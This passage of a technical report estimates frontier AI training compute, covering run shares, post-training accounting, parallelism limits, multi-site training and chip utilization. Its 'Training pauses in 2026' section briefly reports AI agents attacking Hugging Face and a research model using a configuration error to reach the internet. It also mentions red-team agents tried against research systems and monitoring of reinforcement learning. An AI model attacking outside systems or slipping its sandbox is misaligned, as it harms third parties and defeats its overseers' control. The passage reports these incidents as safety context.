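The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 16, although both assume the same hardware. No plausible error in the size of OpenAI's fleet would make that much difference, since the 90% range for the fleet spans less than a factor of two. OpenAI would have matched Grok 4, the largest training run known to Epoch AI, by using a fifth of its R&D compute, and a run using all of it would have been about five times larger.

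### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI had far more compute in 2025 than in 2024, but it probably used less to train its next flagship model, GPT-5, than it had used to train GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this mainly to better returns from post-training.

Until 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Then new reinforcement learning methods produced "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch estimated that tripling post-training compute now helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, at a small fraction of the cost. In its example, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance from $20 million of pre-training and $2 million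 of the new post-training. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies with the benchmark.

This doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch says OpenAI had neither the time nor the compute for the necessary experiments. Reinforcement learning needs a lot of testing, and each test takes more time and compute on a larger model. It also needs suitable practice tasks, which take time to build. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had expected a GPT-5 since late 2023. A smaller model would also be cheaper to serve, but Epoch wasn't sure how much that mattered to OpenAI.

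OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion to about $9 billion while the final run of its flagship shrank, so GPT-5's final run must have used a much smaller share of OpenAI's compute than GPT-4.5's did. At 40% utilization, the midpoints for GPT-4.5 give about 2.6e26 FLOP. A 90-day run of that size in the spring of 2025 would have needed 85,000 H100e, or about 13% of the 640,000 that OpenAI would have had by then if its fleet grew steadily. GPT-5 used fewer FLOP, but its share could still have been higher than 13% if reinforcement learning left many chips idle.

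A reasonable forecast, as opposed to a ceiling, is that one run uses 5% to 35% of the developer's compute. The geometric midpoint is about 13%, with a factor of 2.6 on either side. For OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, this gives 2.7e26 to 1.9e27 FLOP for a 90-day run. The range is a judgement based mostly on two models from one company, and it is wider than the allowance for uncertainty in any earlier step of a one-year forecast.

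Epoch expected the decline to be temporary. Post-training started from such a small base that developers could multiply it many times without spending much, but once it made up a large part of the total, further growth would require bigger runs. On that view, GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5, though Epoch listed reasons it might not, including shortages of good pre-training data and of practice tasks for reinforcement learning.

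### Whether post-training counts

When post-training used 1% of the compute, leaving it out of the total made no practical difference. Epoch cites an estimate that post-training compute is growing tenfold every four months. Starting from 100 units of pre-training and 1 of post-training, and holding pre-training constant, the total would rise from 101 to 110 after four months, 200 after eight and 1,100 after a year. Epoch didn't think such growth could last much more than a year, but after only eight months, a figure for pre-training alone would be half of the true total.

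Dean's split changes more slowly. He put post-training at 40% of training compute in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 60% in 2026. By his figures, a 2026 estimate that covers only pre-training has to be multiplied by 2.5 to get total training compute.

Post-training takes up a larger share of a run's chip time than of its FLOP. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilization for pre-training but only 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, and their technical appendix uses an even lower range. If a run spends half its time on pre-training at 25% utilization and half on reinforcement learning at 10%, reinforcement learning supplies 29% of the FLOP, and the whole run does 30% less computation than the same chips would do in the same time on pre-training alone. A forecaster who assumes 40% utilization throughout would overstate this run's compute by more than a factor of two.

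Models that share a base raise a different problem, which is whether to count the base's compute as part of each model's total. OpenAI built its first reasoning models on top of existing ones, presumably GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and Epoch estimated that the extra training took between 1% and 30% of the compute used to train the base. A reasoning model's recorded training compute is therefore 1.01 to 1.3 times that of the base if the record includes the base, or 0.01 to 0.3 times if it includes only the added training. Both methods are defensible, but the choice between them could greatly change the number of models counted above a regulatory threshold.

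Synthetic data is harder still to classify. Dean imagined OpenAI using GPT-4o to write candidate answers, grading them, and keeping about one token in sixteen, so most of the compute would produce text that no model trains on. The usual definition of training compute excludes this work. In Dean's split, including it would raise the total for training runs by 50%. Epoch also asks whether the total for a small model that learned from a large model's output should include the compute used to train the large model.

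### Training pauses in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI twice stopped training its most capable models because of safety concerns, although it had the chips to continue. The first pause came after its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. OpenAI also had early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have what its safety policy calls "Critical" hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models meant for release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold that day while researchers ran smaller ones to test their safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that many other jobs involving Astra were also waiting for more secure systems. According to Fortune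 (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any of its AI development over safety.

The second pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after stopping them, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems and fixed the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

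Pauses this short have little effect on a supply forecast. If a developer has a fixed deadline, losing two weeks from a 90-day run cuts the run's compute by 16%, and losing 11 days cuts it by 12%. If the developer finishes later, the run loses no compute, and a fleet that grows fourfold a year will be 5% larger after two weeks. A hold on the largest run can matter much more, because a smaller run may then be the largest one that takes place.

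Company policies only partly indicate when this will happen. OpenAI's policy committed it to pausing development at the Critical threshold. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Safety work also uses compute during training. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning in which its more capable models use tools, and it estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. Most of the work in such a run can be inference. If all of the work were inference, monitoring would leave a fixed number of chips with about 83% of their time for the run itself.

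## How many chips can work on one run

A developer that sets aside 500,000 chips for one run has to get them all to train the same model. The chips exchange data throughout the run, and as their number grows, the exchange can take longer than the arithmetic. Slow links lower the utilization term of the supply formula because chips wait for data. If some chips can't be connected to the rest, the developer can't use them in the run, which lowers the run share term.

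### Four ways to divide the work

A language model is a stack of layers, often around a hundred, and most of the computation in each layer is multiplying large matrices. Training happens in steps called updates. In each update, the chips process a batch of text, calculate how to change every parameter so that the model predicts the text better (the gradient), and apply the changes.

*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) analyses four ways to share this work. Data parallelism gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and part of the batch. Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer across chips. Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips, and each chip passes its results to the next. Expert parallelism applies only to sparse models, in which each layer has several alternative sub-networks, called experts,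 and each token passes through only one or a few of them. It puts different experts on different chips.

The methods differ greatly in how much data they send. The table applies the formulas of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph to a 100-layer model with matrices of 12,288 by 49,152, the size used in the open model Falcon-180B. The batch is 4 million tokens, and each method splits the work eight ways.

| Method | What the chips exchange | Numbers sent per update |
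|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | results passed from one layer to the next | 0.7 trillion |
| Data | gradients for every parameter | 1.7 trillion |
| Expert (if the model is sparse) | tokens on their way to an expert | 8.5 trillion |
| Tensor | partial results of every multiplication | 140 trillion |

Tensor parallelism needs about 80 times as much communication as data parallelism here, so developers mostly keep it inside one server, where Nvidia's NVLink connections are much faster than the network between servers. Data parallelism suits long distances because each copy of the model receives about two numbers per parameter per update, regardless of the number of copies, and doesn't need them until the end of the batch.

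Pipeline parallelism sends the least but can leave chips idle, since the last chips have nothing to do until the first ones finish. Developers reduce the waiting by cutting the batch into small pieces that follow each other through the pipeline:

idle fraction = (stages − 1) ÷ (stages − 1 + pieces)

With 16 stages and 64 pieces, chips are idle 19% of the time. A newer schedule removes nearly all of this idle time if there are about twice as many pieces as stages. Large runs combine several ways of splitting the work, because splitting it a little in each way needs less traffic between chips than splitting it very finely in one.

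### Why batch size limits the number of chips

Data and pipeline parallelism both split the batch into pieces, which can't be arbitrarily small. At 8 bits, an H100 can do about 300 multiplications and additions in the time it takes to load one byte from memory. It therefore spends most of its time waiting for data from memory unless the matrices it multiplies are roughly 900 by 900 or larger.

A developer can create work for more chips by enlarging the batch, but only up to a point. A gradient calculated from more text is more accurate, and eventually the extra accuracy stops helping. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use an approximation from McCandlish and colleagues:

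progress per update = maximum progress ÷ (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)

At a tenth of the critical batch size, doubling the batch gives 83% more progress per update, nearly in proportion to the added compute, but at the critical batch size it gives only 33% more. The developer could still keep twice as many chips busy, but much of their work would be wasted.

Larger runs have larger critical batch sizes, but researchers disagree about how fast these grow. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume growth with the sixth root of training compute, while DeepSeek's researchers found something close to the cube root. With a thousand times more compute, a run could use a batch about 3 times as large by the first estimate and about 10 times as large by the second. Bergsma and colleagues (2025), as reported in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025), found growth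 with roughly the square root of the amount of training data. Under the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, data grows with the square root of compute, so their result implies growth with the fourth root of compute, or a batch about 6 times as large.

### Where efficiency starts to fall

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model takes the hardware's arithmetic, memory and network speeds, and the fixed delay in starting a calculation or sending a message. It also takes the batch size, the number of layers and the length of the training run, and it uses the Chinchilla rule to set the size of the AI model being trained. Their software then searches the possible ways to divide the work to find the smallest cluster that can finish in three months.

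For a model that isn't sparse, their equations reduce to this estimate of the largest run that keeps the chips busy, in FLOP:

largest efficient run ≈ (batch size ÷ layers × duration ÷ *τ*)² ÷ 480

Here *τ* is the shortest time that one matrix multiplication can take before the hardware starts to wait for data. For servers with eight H100s, network and memory speeds make *τ* about 100 microseconds. For a three-month run with a 100-layer model and a batch of 4 million tokens, the limit is 2e28 FLOP, about 40 times the compute of Grok 4. If data could move instantly once a transfer started, only the fixed delays would matter, so *τ* would fall to about 9 microseconds and the limit would rise to 3e30 FLOP.

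The square in the formula makes these estimates very sensitive to their inputs. Doubling the batch size allows a model with twice as many parameters, which needs twice as much data, so the limit quadruples. Doubling the duration has the same effect.

The full simulation agrees with the simple formula. Its efficient limit, the size at which utilization falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain, is 2e28 FLOP for the H100 and 3e28 for the older A100. Faster chips alone don't raise the limit. The H100 does slightly worse because Nvidia roughly tripled the server's arithmetic speed but only doubled its network speed.

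Runs beyond 2e28 FLOP are still possible, but less efficient. When network speed is the constraint, utilization falls with roughly the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so ten times as many chips do about five times as much work. Delays eventually impose a hard limit, and it's possible to calculate it directly:

- Each layer needs four multiplications in sequence, two on the way through the model and two on the way back. At 9 microseconds each, 100 layers take 3.6 milliseconds per update.
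- Three months then have room for 2.2 billion updates, which process 8.6e15 tokens at 4 million per update.
- By the Chinchilla rule, that is enough data for 4.3e14 parameters. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the run comes to about 2e31 FLOP.

No number of extra chips would shorten the 3.6 milliseconds. Epoch AI's 2024 study put this "latency wall" at 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP.

The next table shows how far the efficient limit for H100s moves under other assumptions.

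| Assumption | Largest efficient run |
|---|---|
| Standard H100 servers | 2e28 FLOP |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1e29 FLOP |
| NVLink speed between all chips | 4e29 FLOP |
| NVLink speed and shorter delays | 5e31 FLOP |
| Batch size grows with the cube root of compute | 3e33 FLOP |

Batch size matters more than any of the hardware changes, although Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the last row rather optimistic. Models with fewer, wider layers would help in the same way. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's limits are too high partly because they ignore chip failures and assume that sparse models spread tokens evenly among experts. Many developers also train smaller models on more data than the Chinchilla rule suggests, which lowers the limits because it requires more updates and leaves smaller matrices to divide.

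These limits don't yet constrain training runs. If OpenAI had used 80% of its end-of-2025 fleet for 90 days, it would have reached 4.3e27 FLOP, about a fifth of the efficient limit. A run of 1e30 FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices, so cost would probably limit developers long before fixed delays did.

### Newer servers, larger batches and failures

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 server connects 72 chips by NVLink, while the H100 server connects eight. The GB200 server has about 22 times the H100 server's 16-bit arithmetic speed and nine times its external network speed. If memory speed increases in proportion to arithmetic speed, *τ* falls to just under 30 microseconds and the efficient limit rises more than tenfold, to roughly 2.5e29 FLOP. This is a rough estimate because the formula treats a whole server as one chip, but it suggests that the original limit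 of 2e28 FLOP is too low for current hardware.

The batch size of 4 million tokens also looks low. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with batches of up to 63 million, and some speculate that OpenAI reached 60 million with GPT-4. A batch 15 times larger would raise the limit 225-fold for an otherwise identical model. Sparse models gain less, because they divide the batch among their experts. Epoch AI extrapolates from the results of Bergsma and colleagues to a batch of 1.1 billion tokens for a dataset of 2,000 trillion tokens. That dataset would be more than 60 times larger than the one Meta used for Llama 4 Behemoth, so the extrapolation could be badly wrong.

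Chip failures may be a more immediate problem than data movement. If each chip fails once a year, a cluster of 1.2 million has a failure every 26 seconds on average. Google researchers simulated such clusters in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) and measured goodput, the share of chip time that goes to useful training steps.

| Chips | One group that stops at each failure | One group that continues without the failed part | Eight independent groups |
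|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% |
| 600,000 | 38% | 69% | 94% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% |

In the simplest setup, sixteen times as many chips do only four times as much useful work. The researchers deliberately chose a harsh failure rate, and their real experiments used thousands of chips, not millions, so the percentages are a poor basis for adjusting a forecast. But they show why developers would want to divide a very large cluster into groups that can keep working when another group stops, even inside one building.

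### An 11,000 km network

The main reason to train across several sites is electricity, since it's easier to find ten sites with one gigawatt each than a single site with ten. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, September 2024) already described single-site training as close to its breaking point because of power, permits and construction times.

Epoch AI's 2024 study tested whether distance would prevent this. It imagined an 11,000 km loop of optical fiber connecting major US data centers. Light in fiber travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so a signal needs 55 milliseconds to go round. Combining the gradients takes two trips, or 110 milliseconds. The limit on the run follows in three steps:

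300 days ÷ 0.11 seconds ≈ 240 million updates

240 million updates × 60 million tokens ≈ 1.4e16 tokens

6 × (1.4e16 ÷ 20) parameters × 1.4e16 tokens ≈ 6e31 FLOP

This limit assumes the arithmetic takes no time. If processing each batch took another 110 milliseconds, there would be half as many updates, and the limit would fall to a quarter, or about 1.5e31 FLOP. That is still far above any run expected this decade.

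Bandwidth, the amount of data a link carries per second, is more restrictive. One large network switch handles 51.2 terabits per second. For a model with 16 trillion parameters and gradients stored at 8 bits, combining the gradients through one such switch takes 2 × 16e12 × 8 ÷ 51.2e12 = 5 seconds. Over 300 days that allows about 5 million updates and 3.1e14 tokens, roughly what the Chinchilla rule requires for a model of that size. This limits the training run to 3e28 FLOP.

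Developers can raise the bandwidth limit by adding fiber and switches, but they can't remove the delay set by the speed of light. Epoch expected bandwidth between sites to reach 4,000 to 20,000 terabits per second by 2030, enough for runs of 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP.

In October 2025, Epoch AI worked out a more detailed plan for a 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites in the eastern US, linked by 4,800 km of fiber. The run would take about 100 days and reach 5e28 FLOP. With a batch of 1.1 billion tokens, each update would have 4.8 seconds for processing. The sites could combine the gradients in 0.22 seconds over links of 6,000 terabits per second, so communication would add at most five days. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the $90 billion or more needed to build the data centers.

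The plan depends heavily on that batch size. With batches of 60 million tokens, the run would need 33 million updates, with only 0.26 seconds for each, and communication could lengthen the run by 85%. More fiber couldn't reduce the delay to Epoch's 5% target, because 5% of 0.26 seconds is 13 milliseconds and signal travel alone takes 24 milliseconds. A developer would then have to choose sites closer together or synchronize less often.

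### Runs that have used several sites

Google reportedly trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, across multiple data centers. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, it isn't clear how many there were or how far apart they were. Google later used data parallelism to split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings. According to Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*, Google DeepMind has trained models across more than one campus. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) classes OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as trained at many sites and xAI's Grok 3 as trained at a single site.

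There is less evidence for training across long distances. In May 2025 Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart. Microsoft plans to connect its large AI data centers so they can train together across regions, and has designed one of them, Fairwater in Wisconsin, for multiple gigawatts. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said Microsoft had signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion. Spending on that scale is good evidence that Microsoft wants the option, but it doesn't show that the company has trained a frontier model this way.

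Companies are also still planning very large single sites. Crusoe, a data center builder, says its 1.8-gigawatt project in Wyoming could grow to 10 gigawatts. Epoch expects developers to prefer one campus as long as they can get enough power, because multiple sites mean more links that can fail, more complicated software and more permits.

### Training with less communication

Developers can also reduce the amount of communication. In DiLoCo, a 2023 method from Google DeepMind, each site trains its own copy of the model for many updates, up to 500 in the original experiments. The sites then average their changes and apply the average to a shared model, from which they all continue. Synchronizing once every 500 updates cuts total traffic 500-fold. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in parts while training continues and compresses the data, which lowers the bandwidth the links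 need by about a factor of 100.

However, the copies drift apart between synchronizations, and their average is worse than the model ordinary training would have produced. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites results in which going from one site to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the compute. Its simple extrapolation implies that 10,000 participants would need six times the compute of a centralized run, and the same rule gives values for numbers of participants in between.

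| Sites | Compute needed to match one site |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 times |
| 8 | 1.5 times |
| 23 | 1.8 times |
| 10,000 | 6 times |

By this rule, a 10-gigawatt cluster spread over 23 sites would produce a model no better than a 5.4-gigawatt cluster at one site could. The links would need only about 60 terabits per second instead of 6,000, but that saving isn't worth a worse model to a developer that can buy the whole network for $410 million.

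More recent results are more favourable. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo trained models of up to 9 billion parameters on eight groups of chips that did not wait for each other, and matched the results of ordinary data parallelism. With 16 groups, the results were slightly worse. Another test combined two generations of TPU that ran at different speeds, without slowing the faster chips or making the model worse. This matters for a forecast that counts a whole fleet, because fleets contain chips of different ages.

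These tests are still small. The largest by compute trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, which took 3e22 FLOP, about 17,000 times less than Grok 4. Google's team notes, however, that *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (Acker, Becker, Nedelkoski et al., 2025) reported worse models with DiLoCo than with data parallelism. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026), published three months after Google's paper, still describes the loss of efficiency with more participants as an obstacle to scaling.

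Volunteers and small companies have used similar methods to train models over the ordinary internet. By December 2025 their largest pre-training runs had used 6e22 to 6e23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the frontier, according to Epoch AI. A 2026 paper describes a larger model trained this way, the 72-billion-parameter Covenant-72B. These projects are growing about 20-fold a year, but Epoch doesn't expect them to catch up this decade, so a forecast of the largest run before 2030 can leave them out.

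DiLoCo also makes training compute a less reliable measure of a model's capability. The chips perform as many FLOP as they would in an ordinary run, so a run across 23 sites could set a record for training compute and still produce a weaker model than a somewhat smaller run at one site. A regulator's compute threshold would count all of those FLOP.

Reinforcement learning is easier to distribute than pre-training. A site can generate attempts at tasks with a slightly outdated model, often two to five updates behind, and it sends back text and scores rather than gradients. INTELLECT-2, a 2025 run, used over 800 machines connected by the internet. As reinforcement learning takes up more of a run, where the chips are matters less.

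### Building, campus or fleet

A forecaster first has to avoid counting the same restriction twice. Run shares estimated from past runs, such as the 5% to 35% range for OpenAI, already reflect whatever sites the developer was able to connect. The number of chips in a run is therefore the smaller of two quantities:

chips in the run = smaller of (developer's compute × run share) and (chips the developer can connect)

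At the end of 2025, for example, Anthropic had about 1.19 million H100e in total, of which about 300,000 were at its New Carlisle site.

| Run share | Chips wanted | Available at one site | Error if sites can be connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 155,000 | 300,000 | none |
| 35% | 417,000 | 300,000 | 1.4 times too low |
| 80% | 952,000 | 300,000 | 3.2 times too low |

The choice between campus and fleet makes little difference to a forecast of an ordinary run in the next year, but it matters for a ceiling, where the run share is high. The worst mistake would be to multiply 13% by New Carlisle's quarter of the fleet, which gives 39,000 chips, four times too low.

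A single building is rarely the right unit for a frontier run now, because Google has already trained across buildings. Counting one building makes sense for an older run, or when the developer is known to have put the run in a particular building. On a campus of four similar buildings, counting only one would make the ceiling on chips four times too low.

For pre-training over the next year or two, the best default ceiling is the number of chips on one campus. Counting the developer's whole fleet is reasonable if it has dedicated fiber between its sites, if most of the run is reinforcement learning, or if the forecast reaches far enough ahead for the developer to build those links. With enough bandwidth and large batches, deducting 5% for communication is sufficient.

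The same choice has a similar effect on forecasts for 2030. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that by then a single US campus could support runs of 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP, and a network of sites could support runs of 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP. The geometric midpoints are 5.5e28 for the campus and 2e29 for the network, so assuming the wrong setup changes the forecast by a factor of nearly four.

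## How much of the chips' peak speed is used

The chips in a training run reach only part of their peak speed. The usual measure of that part is model FLOP utilization (MFU), which Google's 2022 paper on its PaLM model made popular:

utilization = (6 × active parameters × tokens) ÷ (chips × peak FLOP/s × seconds)

The numerator is the arithmetic that training requires, and the denominator is the arithmetic the chips could have done in the same time. Active parameters are the ones used to process each token, which means all of them in a dense model and a small fraction in a sparse one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the factor of 6 comes from two operations per parameter per token in the forward pass (one multiplication and one addition) and about four in the backward pass, which calculates the gradient.

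The formula leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the ones before it. Some developers count it, which can make a large difference. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), attention makes up 22% of the arithmetic for an 8-billion-parameter model that reads 8,192 tokens at a time, so counting it makes the same run look 29% more efficient. A forecaster who estimates training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens needs a utilization figure that leaves attention out too.

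### Measures that look like MFU

To save memory, developers often have chips discard intermediate results and recalculate them later, which adds about a third to the arithmetic. Hardware utilization includes this repeated work, but MFU doesn't. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a model trained at 26% MFU on 256 Nvidia GB200 chips. Counting the repeated work raised the figure to 33%, close to the hardware reading of 34%.

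The "GPU utilization" on a monitoring screen is less informative than MFU. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) points out that this number can stay high while MFU drops, because a chip waiting for data from memory can still register as busy.

Developers usually quote MFU for the periods when training was running and report the share of time it was running, or goodput, separately. The supply formula uses the full length of the run, including stoppages, so it needs both:

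overall utilization = MFU while running × share of time running

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 chips over 72 days, using 3.8e25 FLOP. That works out to about 38% of the chips' peak speed over the whole period, at the low end of the 38% to 43% that Meta measured while training was running.

### DeepSeek-V3 at two precisions

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published nearly everything needed to calculate utilization for its V3 model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training on Nvidia H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 made to comply with export rules. It has slower NVLink connections but the same peak 16-bit and 8-bit speeds as the H100.

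6 × 37e9 × 14.8e12 ≈ 3.29e24 FLOP

2.664e6 hours × 3,600 seconds ≈ 9.59e9 chip-seconds

3.29e24 ÷ (9.59e9 × 989e12) ≈ 35% of the 16-bit peak

3.29e24 ÷ (9.59e9 × 1,978e12) ≈ 17% of the 8-bit peak

Both results are defensible because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at 8 bits and the rest at higher precision. Either gives the right training compute when multiplied by the peak speed used to calculate it.

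Even 35% may be slightly too high as an overall figure. The 2.664 million hours are exactly 14.8 times the 180,000 hours that DeepSeek gives for each trillion tokens, so the total probably comes from a typical training speed and leaves out stoppages.

The share of peak speed used becomes more ambiguous as numerical precision falls. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* measures the speed of 4-bit training against the 16-bit peak and notes that the result can exceed 100%.

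### Published values

Detailed figures for 2026 come mostly from smaller developers. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model trained with 5.7e22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers a much larger run, which produced Reflection's first open model, Beam. Beam is a sparse model with 501 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active.

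| Model | Published | Chip | Chips in the run | Precision | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 2022 | TPU v4 | 6,144 | 16-bit | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | H100 | 8,192–16,384 | 16-bit | 38–43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | H800 | 2,048 | mixed, with 8-bit | 35% of 16-bit peak |
| EngGPT2 | March 2026 | GPU | up to 512 | — | 21% |
| Beam | November 2026 | GB300 | 6,144 | mostly 16-bit | 18–21% |

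The two 2026 language models used about half as large a share of their chips' peak speed as the older ones did. Cluster size doesn't explain the drop, since PaLM and Beam trained on the same number of chips. The table includes no runs by OpenAI or Anthropic, whose engineers may well do better than Reflection did on its first open model.

Part of the explanation may be that peak speed has risen faster than the speed developers can use. Reflection puts the GB300's 16-bit peak at 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, more than twice the H100's. At 21% utilization, each GB300 did about 470 trillion useful FLOP/s, only 18% more than an H100 did in training Llama 3.1 405B. The comparison is imperfect because Llama was dense and Beam is sparse. But a forecaster who counted each new chip as 2.5 H100e and assumed 40% utilization would have overestimated Beam's speed by a factor of two, even without counting stoppages.

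### Why utilization falls

Splitting the work over more chips lowers utilization even in small clusters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the communication overhead of one common method at 10% to 15% on 64 GPUs, and the idle time in a four-stage pipeline at 15% to 25%. Placing a job on GPUs scattered at random across a 512-GPU cluster can make it two to three times slower. With good engineering, though, a larger cluster needn't be much less efficient. When Meta trained Llama, utilization stayed within a range of five percentage points across stages on 8,192 and 16,384 chips, so doubling the cluster can't have lowered it by more than that.

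Sparse models also have to send tokens to their experts. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that on the H800, DeepSeek assigned up to 20 of each chip's processing units to communication, which left fewer for training. Training at 8 bits adds overhead too, because the chip has to keep moving partial results to other circuits for rescaling.

Software also affects utilization. Reflection found that one routine in its training code took up so much of each chip that communication stalled. Replacing it cut the time per training step by 10%. Utilization on a new type of chip therefore tends to improve as engineers find such problems, so the first published figures may underestimate later utilization.

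Long contexts lower MFU further. Beam's MFU fell to 13.7% when Reflection trained it on sequences of 32,000 tokens, and to 7.7% at 512,000. Some of this decline occurs because Reflection leaves attention out of its count of the arithmetic. Attention was only about 2% of the arithmetic in pre-training, but its share grows with sequence length. The long-context stages lasted under four days in total, compared with 22 days of pre-training, so they had little effect on the run's total compute.

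### Interruptions

Meta recorded 466 interruptions during a 54-day period of training Llama 3.1 405B. Of these, 419 were unplanned, or about one every three hours. Training still ran more than 90% of the time.

Beam's pre-training restarted 103 times in 21.9 days and had a goodput of 77%, so it lost about five days. Reflection used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 of those days, and failures and restarts took up the other 3.3 or so. The median restart took 9.7 minutes, and 103 restarts of that length would take about 17 hours. The rest of the loss must have come from longer stoppages and from repeating work done since the model was last saved.

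Goodput doesn't capture the whole cost of a restart. After each one, the chips typically needed 34 minutes to get back to 90% of their normal speed, and 19 times the run crashed again before it had fully recovered. These slow periods pulled Beam's average MFU down from 21% to 18%. Including the stoppages, its overall utilization was:

(6 × 23.4e9 × 23.8e12) ÷ (6,144 × 2,250e12 × 1.89e6 seconds) ≈ 13%

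Reflection also kept 8 of the 72 chips in each rack out of the run, as spares that did less important work. The run's 6,144 chips therefore came from racks that held 6,912. A forecaster who starts from installed chips has to deduct these spares, unless the run share already excludes them.

Both runs had fewer failures than the one per chip per year that Google assumed in its simulations. Llama had one unplanned interruption for roughly every six chip-years, and Beam had one restart for every three and a half. Much of the lost time is also avoidable. Reflection held its fixes for a planned restart near the end of the run, and goodput rose from 73% to 92% for the last fifth of the training steps.

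### Reinforcement learning

Much of reinforcement learning is inference. The model generates its attempts one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to read parameters and stored text from memory, so their arithmetic units are idle most of the time.

Even for one model on one type of chip, the share of peak speed used depends on whether the chip is reading or writing text. In DeepSeek's public service, an H800 reads about 4,000 tokens of new text per second but writes only 1,850, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). Each token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter in both cases, since neither involves a backward pass.

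| Work on DeepSeek-V3 | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|
| Training | 35% |
| Reading text | 30% |
| Writing text | 14% |

Reinforcement learning can use a smaller share of peak speed than this, because some attempts take far longer than others and the tools the model uses add delays. Reflection ran it on about 10,500 GB300s for four weeks and generated over 100 million attempts. Between 3.9 and 5.4 chips were generating attempts for every chip that was updating the model, so 16% to 20% of the chips did the updating.

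This ratio allows a rough estimate of overall utilization. Suppose the updating chips achieved 7.7% to 13.7%, as in Beam's long-context training, and that Reflection trained on each token once. Writing a token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter and training on it takes 6, so the total is four-thirds of what the updating chips did:

low end: 16% × 7.7% × 4/3 ≈ 2%

high end: 20% × 13.7% × 4/3 ≈ 4%

With 100 million attempts, 2% to 4% would mean an average of very roughly 50,000 to 110,000 tokens per attempt. That is plausible for long coding tasks and fits within the 256,000-token limit Reflection set in a later stage of post-training. The estimate would be too low if Reflection discarded many attempts and the training compute figure included them.

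EngGPT2's post-training was also less efficient than its main training phase, though by a smaller margin. It took 4,000 GPU-hours to perform 3.6e20 FLOP, or about 25 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, less than half the average speed of the main phase.

These values could rise quickly. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* calls the speed of generating text a critical bottleneck in reinforcement learning, and reports that having the model predict two tokens at once made generation 1.8 times faster. Chips with faster memory should also help. Reflection's ratio of chips generating text to chips updating the model comes from one developer's system in 2026, so a forecaster shouldn't treat it as a constant.

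### Comparison with forecasters' assumptions

Dean assumes that chips run at 30% of peak speed when he estimates a leading developer's total compute budget, and at 40% in some of his projections. For separate stages, he assumes 35% for pre-training, 20% for post-training and 10% for serving customers, all at 16-bit precision. His pre-training figure matches DeepSeek-V3's and is close to Llama's, but well above Beam's. His post-training figure is five to ten times the estimate for Beam's reinforcement learning.

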